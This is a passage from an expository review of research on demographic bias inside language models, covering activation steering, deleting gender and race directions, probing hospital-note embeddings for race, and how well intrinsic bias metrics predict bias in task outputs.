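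Effective steering vectors can be very large compared with natural changes. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) scrambled the worked examples in a prompt so that they no longer showed the task, then restored the task by adding a vector at one layer. For a Qwen model putting verbs into the past tense, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between scrambled and correct prompts. It produced 54% of the effect of copying in the correct prompt's hidden states from that layer onwards. For a Llama model translating English into Spanish, the vector was 26 times as long as the natural difference and produced 82% of the effect. When shrunk to natural length, both vectors produced less than 2%.

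But copying the correct hidden state at that layer alone also did almost nothing. A natural-sized edit to a single layer can miss information that a model uses over several layers, so even if such an edit didn't change the mortgage model's decisions, the remaining information could still affect them. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer in each model, and chose them because steering worked well there.

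It is uncertain how common hidden pathways are in real models. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted some in four language models, with thresholds just above any value that their test prompts produced, much like the threshold of 3 in the invented model. They found that an edited state's distance from natural states was a poor guide to whether the edit had worked through a planted pathway. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on units working outside their normal range, but in an unmodified Qwen model, about 30% did for one kind of edit on a grammar task. They multiplied their difference vectors by at most 5, so the low figures are limited reassurance about a multiplier of 40.

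The mortgage experiment suggests that Gemma's later layers can respond to the racial difference vector when it is strong enough, but the audit found that race had almost no influence on the model's ordinary mortgage decisions. However, adversarial inputs restored biased outputs in both this study and the one by Bouchouchi and colleagues.

### Deleting the gender direction

Bouchouchi and colleagues used deletion to test whether Llama 3.1 8B relies on gender stereotypes when it continues sentences such as "My friend is a nurse". At every layer and token, they deleted the part of the hidden state that lay along that layer's gender direction. They measured the effect on polarisation, which is high when a model makes some professions mostly female and others mostly male. If $b_i$ is the expressed bias for profession $i$ and $m$ is the average over $n$ professions, then

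$$\text{polarisation} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|b_i - m|}{1 + |m|}$$

Two professions with biases of −0.9 and 0.9 have a polarisation of 0.9. If both have a bias of 0.9, the polarisation is 0, because the model treats them alike.

Before any fine-tuning, deletion cut the model's polarisation from 0.44 to 0.08. This is much better evidence that the model ordinarily uses this information than the mortgage reversals are, because the prompts were neutral and the edit did not multiply anything. The drop may still overstate the role of stereotypes. The researchers built the direction from pairs such as "she" and "he", so deleting it could make the model less able to write gendered words at all, and a model that never mentions gender scores as unpolarised. Having the edited model continue "My sister is a nurse" would help test this, by showing whether it still writes "she".

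Fine-tuning reduced expressed bias but left gender readable from the hidden states. It is less clear whether the fine-tuned model still uses that information on ordinary prompts, because the researchers ran deletion on the fine-tuned model only with an adversarial prompt.

Their correlations give some indirect evidence. In the reading texts for English learners, where fine-tuning had removed most of the expressed bias, a profession's hidden gender lean became a much weaker predictor of the gender the model wrote. We would expect this if the model still encoded the stereotypes but had mostly stopped using them for this task. Part of the drop could be automatic, since there was little expressed bias left to predict. In bedtime stories, where fine-tuning had not helped, the correlation stayed high. Deletion reduced the bias in stories from the original model. The fine-tuned model therefore probably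 still uses the stereotypes when it writes stories.

### A hidden female lean and a male answer

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, ran both tests on four models that take images as well as text. They generated pictures of faceless or obscured people at work in 15 occupations. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost always avoided mentioning gender. When asked to guess the person's gender, the models usually answered "male", even for most jobs that women dominate. Qwen2-VL, for instance, guessed male for 88% of the hairdressers.

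The researchers measured what the models encoded by comparing the hidden state for each image patch with words such as "mother" and "father". For jobs such as florist and hairdresser, the states were more similar to the female words in the middle layers, but this difference shrank sharply near the output.

They then deleted a gender direction at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, using 20 images per occupation:

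| Occupation | "Female" guesses before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65% | 30% |
| Preschool teacher | 60% | 40% |
| Librarian | 50% | 40% |
| Pilot | 45% | 30% |
| Firefighter | 0% | 0% |

The samples are small, and only the change for nurses, from 13 images to 6, stands out. For librarians, the number fell from 10 to 8.

The addition test used three occupations for which the model leaned female internally but usually answered "male". Adding a female direction in the middle layers raised the share of "female" answers from about 22% to 100%. Adding a random vector of the same length changed that share by only a few percentage points, so the effect depended on the vector's direction, not just its size. The added direction was derived from pictures of visibly male and female people, while the one removed in the deletion test was derived from words.

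The tests show that gender information in the middle layers affects the guess. The guess was itself biased, in the opposite direction from the hidden lean, so this is not a case of a fair answer concealing a bias. The neutral descriptions come closer to concealment, but the researchers intervened only while the model was guessing, so the tests don't show whether the information affects the descriptions. Fairness training did not create the late collapse, since a version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning had the same pattern in a milder form.

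### Following a label through the layers

A long difference between two groups' hidden states need not favour either decision. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, measured the part that does. They showed a model two CVs, told it to answer "1" or "2", and changed one stated label on the first candidate, such as from male to female. At each layer $l$, they computed

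$$e_l = \left(h_l^{\text{changed}} - h_l^{\text{original}}\right)\cdot(w_1 - w_2)$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights that turn a hidden state into scores for the two answers. A positive value means that the new label favours the candidate. The change has its natural size, because the researchers altered only the prompt.

They compared Olmo-3 32B, an open model, before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. Post-training barely changed any label's effect in early layers, but by the final layer it had shifted the effect by +0.267 for female, +0.440 for Black and −0.083 for disabled. Like the logit lens, this method reads out information at each layer without testing the layer's causal role.

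The bias is visible in the models' outputs, not hidden behind fair answers. Wang and colleagues compared ten instruction-tuned models with their original versions across 177 occupations and found that post-training amplified the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. Across all 20 of their instruction-tuned models, women were 13% more likely than otherwise identical men to get the job.

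The percentages are so large partly because post-training made the models respond more strongly to everything. The weights on qualifications also rose, by 235% to 352%. Dividing each demographic effect by the effect of a year's work experience gives a fairer comparison:

| Label | Log-odds effect before | Log-odds effect after | Equivalent experience before | Equivalent experience after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
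| Female | 0.026 | 0.126 | 3.3 months | 3.8 months |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 2.4 months | 2.9 months |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −4.4 months | −2.6 months |

By this measure, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only slightly, and the penalty for disabled candidates shrank. All three effects still appeared in the outputs after post-training, so we can't assume that such training generally produces equal treatment while leaving the bias inside the model.

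### From trained fairness to prompted fairness

The mortgage and gender experiments tested models whose fairness came from training, but one conclusion also applies to prompting. An instruction leaves the weights unchanged, so the model can still use race or gender under some other prompt in any way it could before. This is less certain after fine-tuning, which could in principle remove an association from the weights.

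The findings about hidden states do not carry over to anti-bias instructions. Fine-tuned Llama still encoded gender for "nurse", but an instruction placed before that word might reduce the gender lean by more or less than fine-tuning did. The relevant direction may also change with the prompt. Nguyen and Tan found race dimensions in applications written as prose. When they averaged out those dimensions in applications written as bulleted lists, Gemma's acceptance rate fell from about 41% to 4%. A researcher who adds an anti-bias instruction should therefore find the direction again with the instruction in place. Otherwise, a null result might only mean that the model now encodes race along a different direction.

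Most evidence from prompted models comes from instructions that failed. The hiring edit by Karvonen and Marks showed that a model can keep using race and gender after being told not to. Nguyen and Tan found that a simple request not to discriminate raised Gemma's admissions bias score from 13.54 to 19.60, while other fairness prompts made it reject nearly every applicant. These results don't show what happens inside a model when an instruction works.

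Testing this requires an instruction that closes the gap without greatly changing the overall acceptance rate. A researcher would first delete the group direction without the instruction. If this closes the gap and deleting random directions does not, the model was using that information. The researcher would then repeat the deletion with the instruction in place. No change would suggest that the model had stopped using the information for this decision. If a new gap appeared, that would suggest the model had been offsetting one use of group information with another. If the researcher could find no direction along which the groups still differed, the instruction might have kept the model from encoding the attribute at all.

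The researcher could also swap only the group component between two matched applicants, at its natural size and in every layer at once. This would avoid the fortyfold push and the risk of missing information that the model uses across several layers.

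## Leakage into other tasks and components

A company rarely uses a language model for only one task. The model that screens CVs may also write the rejection letters, and the software around it may store its hidden states for a search index or a monitoring tool. A bias or attribute that steering has suppressed in one place can reappear in another, which is called leakage. Either a bias from the model's original training carries over to a new task, or another component infers a person's group from vectors it receives from the model.

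Bias carried over to realistic hiring prompts and bedtime stories, but researchers have argued for years about whether it generally does.

### A disputed link

Intrinsic metrics measure bias in a model's representations, while extrinsic metrics measure bias in its performance on a task. Much of the work on debiasing word vectors assumed that lowering intrinsic bias would also lower extrinsic bias. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) found no earlier study that had tested this assumption.

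Their intrinsic measure was the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. It takes two sets of target words, such as male and female words, and two sets of attribute words, such as career words $A$ and family words $B$. Each target word $w$ gets the score

$$s(w) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)$$

and the WEAT result is the difference between the two target sets' average scores, divided by the standard deviation. The tasks were working out whom a pronoun refers to, in English, and detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For the extrinsic measure, they compared how accurately each system handled text about different groups.

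To get enough data points, they made the word vectors both more and less biased, either by changing the training text or by moving words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart. They avoided methods that delete a gender direction because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that these leave a word's neighbours in place. Across hundreds of trained models, WEAT and task bias had a moderately high correlation in a few conditions, but no correlation or a negative one in most.

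Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) got a similar result with 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. They scored each model by how much a measure varied between groups, then checked whether models with a high intrinsic score also had a high extrinsic one. For toxicity and sentiment, the 24 correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and only 11 were positive. None of the five correlations for stereotypes was significant.

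Steed and colleagues (2022) tested what they called the bias transfer hypothesis, that social biases a model absorbs in pretraining reappear as harmful behaviour after it is fine-tuned for a task. They found that reducing bias in the pretrained model did little to reduce harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues (2021), however, had found that reducing bias in the original model could make its behaviour on later tasks fairer.

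### How mismatched measures hide a link

A weak correlation can mean that internal bias has no bearing on the task, or that the two metrics measure different things. The Spanish version of WEAT illustrates the second possibility. Most of its nouns for both science and art are grammatically feminine (*ciencia*, *geometría*, *escultura*, *novela*), and words of the same grammatical gender have similar vectors. A test meant to detect a stereotype about science would partly measure grammar, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues rewrote the word lists.

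Cao and colleagues found a mismatch in their own main comparison. One intrinsic measure used pleasant and unpleasant words, while several of the extrinsic measures concerned toxic language. When they replaced the word lists with toxic and non-toxic words, eight of the nine correlations rose and one stayed the same:

| Where they measured toxicity bias | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
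| Toxic comment detection | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| Hate speech detection | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Text the model wrote | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |

Many of the new correlations were still not significant, but only 12 of the 19 models were suitable for writing text. With a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. For stereotypes about race, comparing the same groups on both measures raised one correlation from −0.08 to 0.19. The 95% interval around 0.19 runs from about −0.43 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a strong positive one.

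Noise makes a real link even harder to find. Suppose that internal bias and task bias have a true correlation of 0.8. Suppose also that internal bias accounts for a quarter of the variation in the intrinsic score, that task bias accounts for half of the variation in the extrinsic score, and that the rest is unrelated noise. The expected correlation between the scores is then

$$0.8 \times \sqrt{0.25 \times 0.5} \approx 0.28$$

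and a study of 12 models would probably report no link.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, but took the words for WEAT from the task tests themselves, which changed some of the results. WEAT then had a moderate to high correlation with bias on WinoBias, the pronoun benchmark, but still little or none with bias in hate speech detection. Even where the correlation was strong, a WEAT score of zero didn't guarantee a fair system, because vectors with that score still produced an accuracy gap of about 0.1 on WinoBias (on a scale from 0 to 1).

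Orgad and colleagues (2022) reduced a model's bias on a task, then examined how it had changed internally. A measure based on probing was better than WEAT at tracking the bias that later returned. However, they had run the probe on the same dataset as the task. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) ran it on WinoBias instead, the correlation with task bias disappeared ($r^2 = 0.025$). A probe run on biographies may therefore be informative about bias in classifying biographies but little else.

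Different intrinsic measures can also disagree about the same models. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five models on a task of predicting people's professions from their biographies. A variant of WEAT correlated strongly with task bias, and the CrowS-Pairs benchmark correlated less strongly. But with only five models, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) concludes from this history that researchers increasingly treat bias as a family of measurements that depend on context. That seems right, and it makes the early null results weak evidence against carry-over.

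### From completing a sentence to answering a prompt

All of these studies trained a system for the task, whereas most people now adapt a model by prompting it. Apple researchers tested prompting in *Bias after Prompting* and used the same measure before and after. They ran WinoBias sentences through two Llama 3 models, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. In the "before" condition the model simply continued the text, and in the "after" condition it answered a multiple-choice question about whom the pronoun referred to. For each occupation $o$, the bias is

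$$b_o = P(\text{picks } o \mid \text{male pronoun}) - P(\text{picks } o \mid \text{female pronoun})$$

A model's overall bias is the average absolute value of $b_o$ over 40 occupations. Transfer, the correlation between the occupations' biases before and after prompting, was at least 0.94 in all four models, with or without worked examples in the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, it stayed at 0.97 or above when the model reasoned step by step.

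The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B on other characteristics, using BBQ questions whose text settles the answer:

| Characteristic | Correlation, no examples | Correlation, three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Age | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Physical appearance | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Religion | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Nationality | 0.42 | 0.66 |

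The figures for age are much weaker evidence than the result for 40 occupations, because age has only two groups, old and not old, and a straight line always fits two points perfectly. Apart from variation between repeated runs, a correlation near 1 for age shows only that the same group came out worse both times.

Differences in how the models produce answers may explain why prompted models carry over their biases when fine-tuned ones often seemed not to. A fine-tuned classification system usually gets a new output layer trained on the task's labelled examples, so it can lose old biases and acquire new ones. A prompted model answers with the same word scores that it uses to continue a text. Cao and colleagues had seen a hint of this, as their intrinsic measure based on word probabilities tended to track task bias better than one based on vector distances, except for religion. The earlier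 work also relied mostly on BERT-like models, which fill in blanks and are far smaller than the prompted models.

But the studies also made different comparisons. Cao and colleagues compared models to see whether those with more internal bias were also more biased on a task. *Bias after Prompting* compared occupations within one model to see whether, for example, "nurse" leans female in both conditions. Both results can be true, because every model could keep its own ranking of occupations even if its overall level of bias before prompting only weakly predicted the level afterwards.

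The "before" measure also measures output, although the paper calls it intrinsic. It records what the model writes when it continues a sentence, so the correlations show only that expressed bias is similar under two kinds of input, not what the hidden states encode. An exploratory test on Mistral did examine the model's internals. Attention heads behaved almost identically in the two conditions, and replacing the output of the ten most biased heads with its average cut bias from 34% to 27%. Doing the same to 20 heads cut it only to 31%, and the paper reports no comparison with randomly chosen heads.

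### When the bias shrinks but the pattern stays

*Bias after Prompting* then tests whether anti-bias prompts stop the transfer. One method adds an ordinary fairness instruction. Another replaces the people in the question with neutral placeholders, then asks again with the original words. A third adds a sentence that reverses the stereotype, for example that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. The table gives each model's overall bias as a percentage, with the transfer correlation in brackets.

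| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8 (0.98) | 9.9 (0.94) | 28.2 (0.97) | 27.8 (0.98) |
| Fairness instruction | 25.8 (0.96) | 11.8 (0.94) | 29.7 (0.98) | 27.1 (0.98) |
| Placeholders | 5.7 (0.69) | 6.0 (0.88) | 18.0 (0.93) | 16.4 (0.95) |
| Reversed stereotype | 18.1 (−0.62) | 29.0 (−0.80) | 15.5 (0.87) | 15.9 (−0.56) |

(The paper prints identical baseline results for Llama 3 8B and Mistral, so one set is probably a copying error. Other control prompts gave about 29% for each model.)

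The fairness instruction made almost no difference. Two methods that had the model reconsider its own answers did no better overall. The paper concludes that no prompting method consistently reduces transfer across models, tasks and groups. On the BBQ questions, for instance, placeholders lowered Llama's correlation for nationality from 0.42 to 0.08 but left the correlation for age at 0.97.

That conclusion is about the correlation, which doesn't measure the size of the bias. If a prompt cut every occupation's bias to a tenth of its original value, most people would call it a success, yet the correlation would be exactly 1. Llama 3 70B showed a similar pattern without any debiasing. Its bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the task changed from free continuation to multiple choice, but the correlation was still 0.94. Placeholders reduced the size of gender bias in all four models, by between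 36% and 80%, but they also lowered Falcon's accuracy on sentences with a clear answer from 93% to 77%.

If prompting reduced a stored tendency's effect on the outputs without erasing the tendency, we would expect a smaller bias but a high correlation, as with a half-followed instruction in the toy hiring model. But partial erasure would produce the same pattern, so we cannot tell the two apart from the outputs.

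The prompt with reversed stereotypes worked more like the toy model's correction. In Llama 3 70B, it reversed the direction of the bias and tripled its size to 29%. Accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype fell from 99% to 83%. In Falcon, the same prompt halved the bias but did not reverse it. An engineer who tuned such a prompt on one model could therefore create a new bias by using it on another.

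Worked examples gave a similar but milder result. Adding 100 examples with counter-stereotyped answers to Llama 3 8B's prompt, with more for the occupations on which it was most biased, reduced its overall bias to 15.1%. The bias often reversed when the grammar determined the answer, but in ambiguous sentences it shrank without changing direction. The overall correlation was 0.91.

Changing the weights did not necessarily remove the pattern either. Instruction tuning lowered Mistral's bias from 40.9% to 34.1% and Falcon's from 30.9% to 29.5%, but the correlations between the original and tuned versions were 0.99 and 0.98. The researchers suggest that better reasoning helps a model respond to anti-bias prompts. Their four models are weak evidence for this, since the strongest one, Llama 3 70B, had a higher correlation under placeholders than the smaller Llama did.

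### Race in a hospital's vectors

The other route to leakage does not require the model to express any bias. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, studied a system that summarises hospital stays. A hospital might restrict access to the original notes but store vectors made from them for search, monitoring or quality analysis. Someone who can see only the vectors might still be able to work out a patient's race.

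They gave Llama 3.1 8B discharge notes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and saved two vectors for each note before the model wrote anything. One was the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The other was the average of the hidden states at all $n$ tokens:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

The prompt did not include the race field from the patient's record. Probes were trained on 20,000 notes to predict that field and tested on 2,500 others, with equal numbers of patients recorded as White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and other. Guessing would therefore be right 20% of the time.

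The researchers ran the test with an ordinary instruction to summarise the note, then again with an added directive to stay neutral about demographics and avoid cues to race. This directly tests whether a prompt removes an attribute from hidden states. The directive came before the note, where it had the best chance of working. The last row of the table shows a version of the model that they fine-tuned to hide race in the last-token vector.

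| Version | Last-token vector | Averaged vector | Finished summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction | 23.6% | about 32% | 30.6% |
| With neutrality directive | 23.4% | about 32% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuned to hide race | 20.3% | about 32% | 29.9% |

The vector columns are for linear probes. For the summaries, the researchers trained a medical version of BERT to guess race from the text.

The directive removed essentially nothing from the last-token vector. The probe was right for 590 notes without it and 585 with it. For Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy similarly fell from 22.8% to 22.0%, a difference of 19 notes that could easily be chance. The directive did change the summaries, but not as intended. With it, 46% contained words such as "race" or "racial identity", compared with less than 0.1% without it. The summaries rarely named a particular group in either case.

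The probes show that the model encoded race, but they don't show that it used race or was biased. Word overlap between the model's summaries and the doctors' was about the same for all five groups, although this crude test could miss differences in tone or emphasis.

Much of the information about race probably comes from the medical history. A classifier trained on the doctors' summaries guessed race correctly 29.8% of the time, about as often as one trained on the model's summaries. Liu and colleagues point to illnesses, medications and social history as likely cues. Removing all of these cues would also take out information that the next doctor needs.

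### Why cleaning one vector left the other readable

The fine-tuned version was trained adversarially, as in the earlier experiments on tweets, with an adversary whose only input was the last-token vector. This time newly trained probes also scored close to chance on that vector, at 20.3% for a linear probe and 20.6% for a small neural network. But probes on the averaged vector were as accurate as before.

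The training had penalised race information only in the last-token vector, which held little of it to begin with, and the model could hide that little without changing what it held elsewhere. Liu and colleagues suggest that the average collects cues from many tokens. A simple calculation supports this. If every token carries the same faint cue plus independent noise, averaging $n$ tokens keeps the cue and divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$. If two groups are only 0.1 standard deviations apart at any one token, the best probe of a single token would rank a random pair from the two groups correctly 53% of the time. Averaging 100 tokens raises the separation to 1 standard deviation and the probe's success rate to 76%. In real notes the noise is not independent and some tokens carry much stronger cues than others, so the calculation shows only the direction of the effect.

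The model's architecture also explains why the summaries hardly changed. The final-layer state at the last prompt token produces only the first word of the summary. To generate later words, the model attends to all the tokens of the note through its earlier layers, where race can remain readable. An auditor who tests the last-token vector is therefore testing a state that the model doesn't use directly for most of the summary.

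Liu and colleagues then applied the adversary to the averaged vector. In the best version they found, a linear probe still identified race 30.8% of the time. Success on the last token varied with the length of training. The linear probe's accuracy was 20.3% after 1,200 steps but 22.7% after 2,000, so a hospital would have to test the exact version it deployed.

Recorded gender was much easier to predict. A linear probe of the averaged vector scored 99.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adversarial training on the last-token vector lowered that vector's score from 76.9% to 70.0%, but the averaged vector still scored 99.5%. The averaged vector's high scores are not surprising, since the dataset included only notes with a section headed "Sex".

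An anti-bias instruction does not control a component that receives only the vectors. If a recruiter's software ranked applicants by how closely the averaged vectors of their CVs matched those of past hires, it could repeat old biases. Gonen and Goldberg gave a similar warning about word vectors. Liu and colleagues showed that a classifier can learn the attribute from such vectors, but they did not test whether a ranking or search component would use it.

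## Whether knowing a person's group counts as bias

The averaged vectors in the hospital experiment revealed a patient's recorded gender almost every time, and few doctors would want that to change. A model that summarises a hospital stay has to encode whether the patient could be pregnant, just as a system translating into Spanish has to encode whether "the doctor" is a woman. If every encoded attribute counted as hidden bias, both systems would count as biased for encoding information their tasks require.

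Race and religion also matter when the task is to recognise discrimination. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 16,000 multiple-choice questions built around such cases. In one, a clothing shop bans its staff from wearing headwear, and the question is whether it could refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap or a hijab. American law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice, so the shop can refuse the cap but not the hijab. A model must connect the hijab with religion to work this out.

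Half of the questions call for a distinction between groups and half call for equal treatment. Two scores measure how well a model tells them apart:

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{N}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A + W}$$

$N$ is the number of questions that call for a distinction, and $A$ is the number of those on which the model singles out the right group. $W$ is the number of equal-treatment questions on which it wrongly singles one out. A model that always answers "both the same" has a DiffAware score of 0 but would do well on most older tests. The researchers reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks, and 32 of them reward a model for treating groups alike. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two of these but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures.

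Adding four anti-bias instructions to the prompts of three larger models lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. Once told to be fair, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Scores fell furthest on value questions, such as whether employers should make a special effort to recruit Black management analysts, where the benchmark's answers may be disputed. But they also fell on factual questions, where the drop can't be defended as a difference of values.

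The models may have the knowledge but fail to apply it. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether each value question called for equal treatment or a distinction before answering it. Across ten models and four sets of questions, this two-step method gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations. DiffAware also rises when a model just makes distinctions more often, so the gain alone doesn't show better judgement. The researchers suggest that models fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. If so, an anti-bias instruction can leave knowledge encoded but unused, which is a problem if the task requires it.

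### Why ignoring a group does not secure fairness

The case against fairness through unawareness, which means hiding a person's group from a model, is older than language models. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues pointed out in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) that other information often reveals the group anyway. Postcodes are the usual example, and *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls the approach "too permissive" for this reason.

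Suppose a lender deletes ethnicity from its records and approves everyone in Northside and no one in Southside. Northside has 90 applicants from ethnic group A and 10 from group B, and Southside has 10 from group A and 90 from group B. The lender approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B without looking at ethnicity. It also can't check for this disparity, because it has deleted the ethnicity data.

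Dwork and colleagues add a less familiar example, in which ignoring the group causes the error even though nobody intends to discriminate. In one community, the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while everywhere else the reverse is true. An employer who doesn't know this looks for talent among finance graduates. The employer may hire the same share of candidates from that community as from elsewhere and still choose the community's weaker candidates. To judge those candidates by the right evidence, the employer has to know which community they come from.

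Their own definition starts from the people. Let $d(x,y)$ measure how different two people are for the purpose of the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $M(x)$ be the probabilities of each outcome for person $x$. A fair system satisfies

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y)$$

for every pair, where $D$ is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If two applicants differ by 0.1, their chances of an interview may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The "awareness" in the title is awareness of this measure of similarity, which can take group into account. An engineer from the first community and a financier from elsewhere could count as nearly identical.

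The difficulty is choosing $d$. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of two applicants who each have a year's experience, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's. There is no obvious distance between them, and a prejudiced employer could choose one that suits it. Dwork and colleagues therefore want the measure to be public and open to revision. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) relaxes the definition so that it needs only a small random sample of the distances, but someone still has to supply that sample.

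The definition limits how a system may treat people, but not what it may represent about them. By this standard, being able to decode race from a hidden state with a probe does not by itself show that the system is unfair.

### When a model reads "black" as a colour

A model can also become more biased as it represents race less. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing how Llama 3 models handled the words "black" and "white", which can refer to race or colour, before and after alignment (post-training).

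The 9,232 prompts were either explicit or implicit. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed with a statement linking, say, "black" with "revolver" and "white" with "wallet". Implicit prompts gave it the same words and asked it to pair them up. The words to be linked with "black" and "white" were good or bad traits, phrases about guilt or innocence, and weapons or harmless objects. On the implicit prompts, random pairing would link "black" with the negative word half the time.

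| Llama 3 70B | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The aligned model's implicit score was only 38.5% when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the words "black" and "white". When the prompt made clear that the words meant colours, the score was 93.6%, almost the same as when the prompt gave no clue to their meaning. The model seemed to treat the ambiguous words as colours.

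To look inside, the researchers took the hidden states for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts and copied them into a new question, "What does [MASK] refer to? Choose one: race or color", in place of the masked word. If the copied state makes "color" more probable, the model probably represented the word as a colour. The race-blind score is the difference between the two changes in probability, averaged over layers:

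$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P(\text{color}) - \Delta P(\text{race})$$

These are the scores for the smaller Llama 3 8B:

| Source of the copied state | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", no clue | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", stated to be colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names that suggest race | −0.038 | −0.345 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the original model represents both meanings, while the aligned one represents race only if the context makes that meaning clear. They suggest that the aligned model's safeguards against bias activate only when it represents race, so ambiguous prompts don't trigger them.

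They tested this by reintroducing the racial meaning of the two words. Replacing the words' hidden states with states taken from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered the aligned 8B model's implicit score from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in early layers and did little after layer 18. Fine-tuning on 431 examples in which the words referred to race lowered the score to 42.4%. Restricting the fine-tuning to the first 20 layers worked just as well, and also cut agreement with explicit stereotypes from 61.1% to 11.5%.

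The results from Sun and colleagues do not fit the usual account, which *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) summarises from earlier work, that alignment suppresses overt stereotyping and leaves the underlying associations intact. Their evidence indicates that alignment changed the model's internals and that this change made its implicit answers more biased. A probe for race would have found less information about race in the more biased model, and the fix was to add that information, the opposite of concept erasure. The hiring study by Wang and colleagues that compared models before and after post-training also found an internal change, which moved the effect of a disability label further towards rejection.

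Some details call for caution. The score barely distinguishes names from colours in the original 8B model (−0.038 against −0.022), so the test may be insensitive there, and it is weak evidence that alignment removed a representation of race the model once had. The aligned 8B model also still agreed with 61.1% of the explicit stereotypes, so it did not appear fair on the surface as the 70B model did. One fine-tuning example explained that Black and White employees experience workplace policies differently because of bias, so the model may have learned about discrimination as well as the meaning of "black". Replacing the hidden states is a cleaner test than fine-tuning, and it had a smaller effect.

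It is also debatable whether pairing the colour black with "guilty" is racial bias. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a person could plausibly take it as racial. This is a reasonable standard for a chatbot that talks to the public, but an association that meets it is weaker evidence of how the model would treat a Black applicant. The lower score with names suggests that the association did not carry over to people whose race was clear.

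### Asking a model to forget

Everyone agrees that race and gender should play no part in some decisions. The obvious approach is to tell a model to ignore them, but this relies on the model's ability to work out what it would have decided without knowing them. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this ability in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*.

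They adapted 65 of the short decision scenarios from Anthropic's 2023 study, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a promotion, and wrote each one for two genders and four races. A further version of each left out race and gender and called the person "they". The response $r$ is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". Because the researchers could run the same model on the redacted version, they knew what it decided when it really didn't have the information, and could measure the average error over $n$ prompts:

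$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|r_i - r_i^{\text{blind}}\right|$$

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redacted version added, original still in the prompt | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models further from their blind decisions. The largest errors came from asking directly for the decision the model would have made without the information. In a scholarship scenario, this request moved GPT-4.1 from favouring men by 0.67 to favouring women by 1.95, the same kind of overcorrection as in the toy model.

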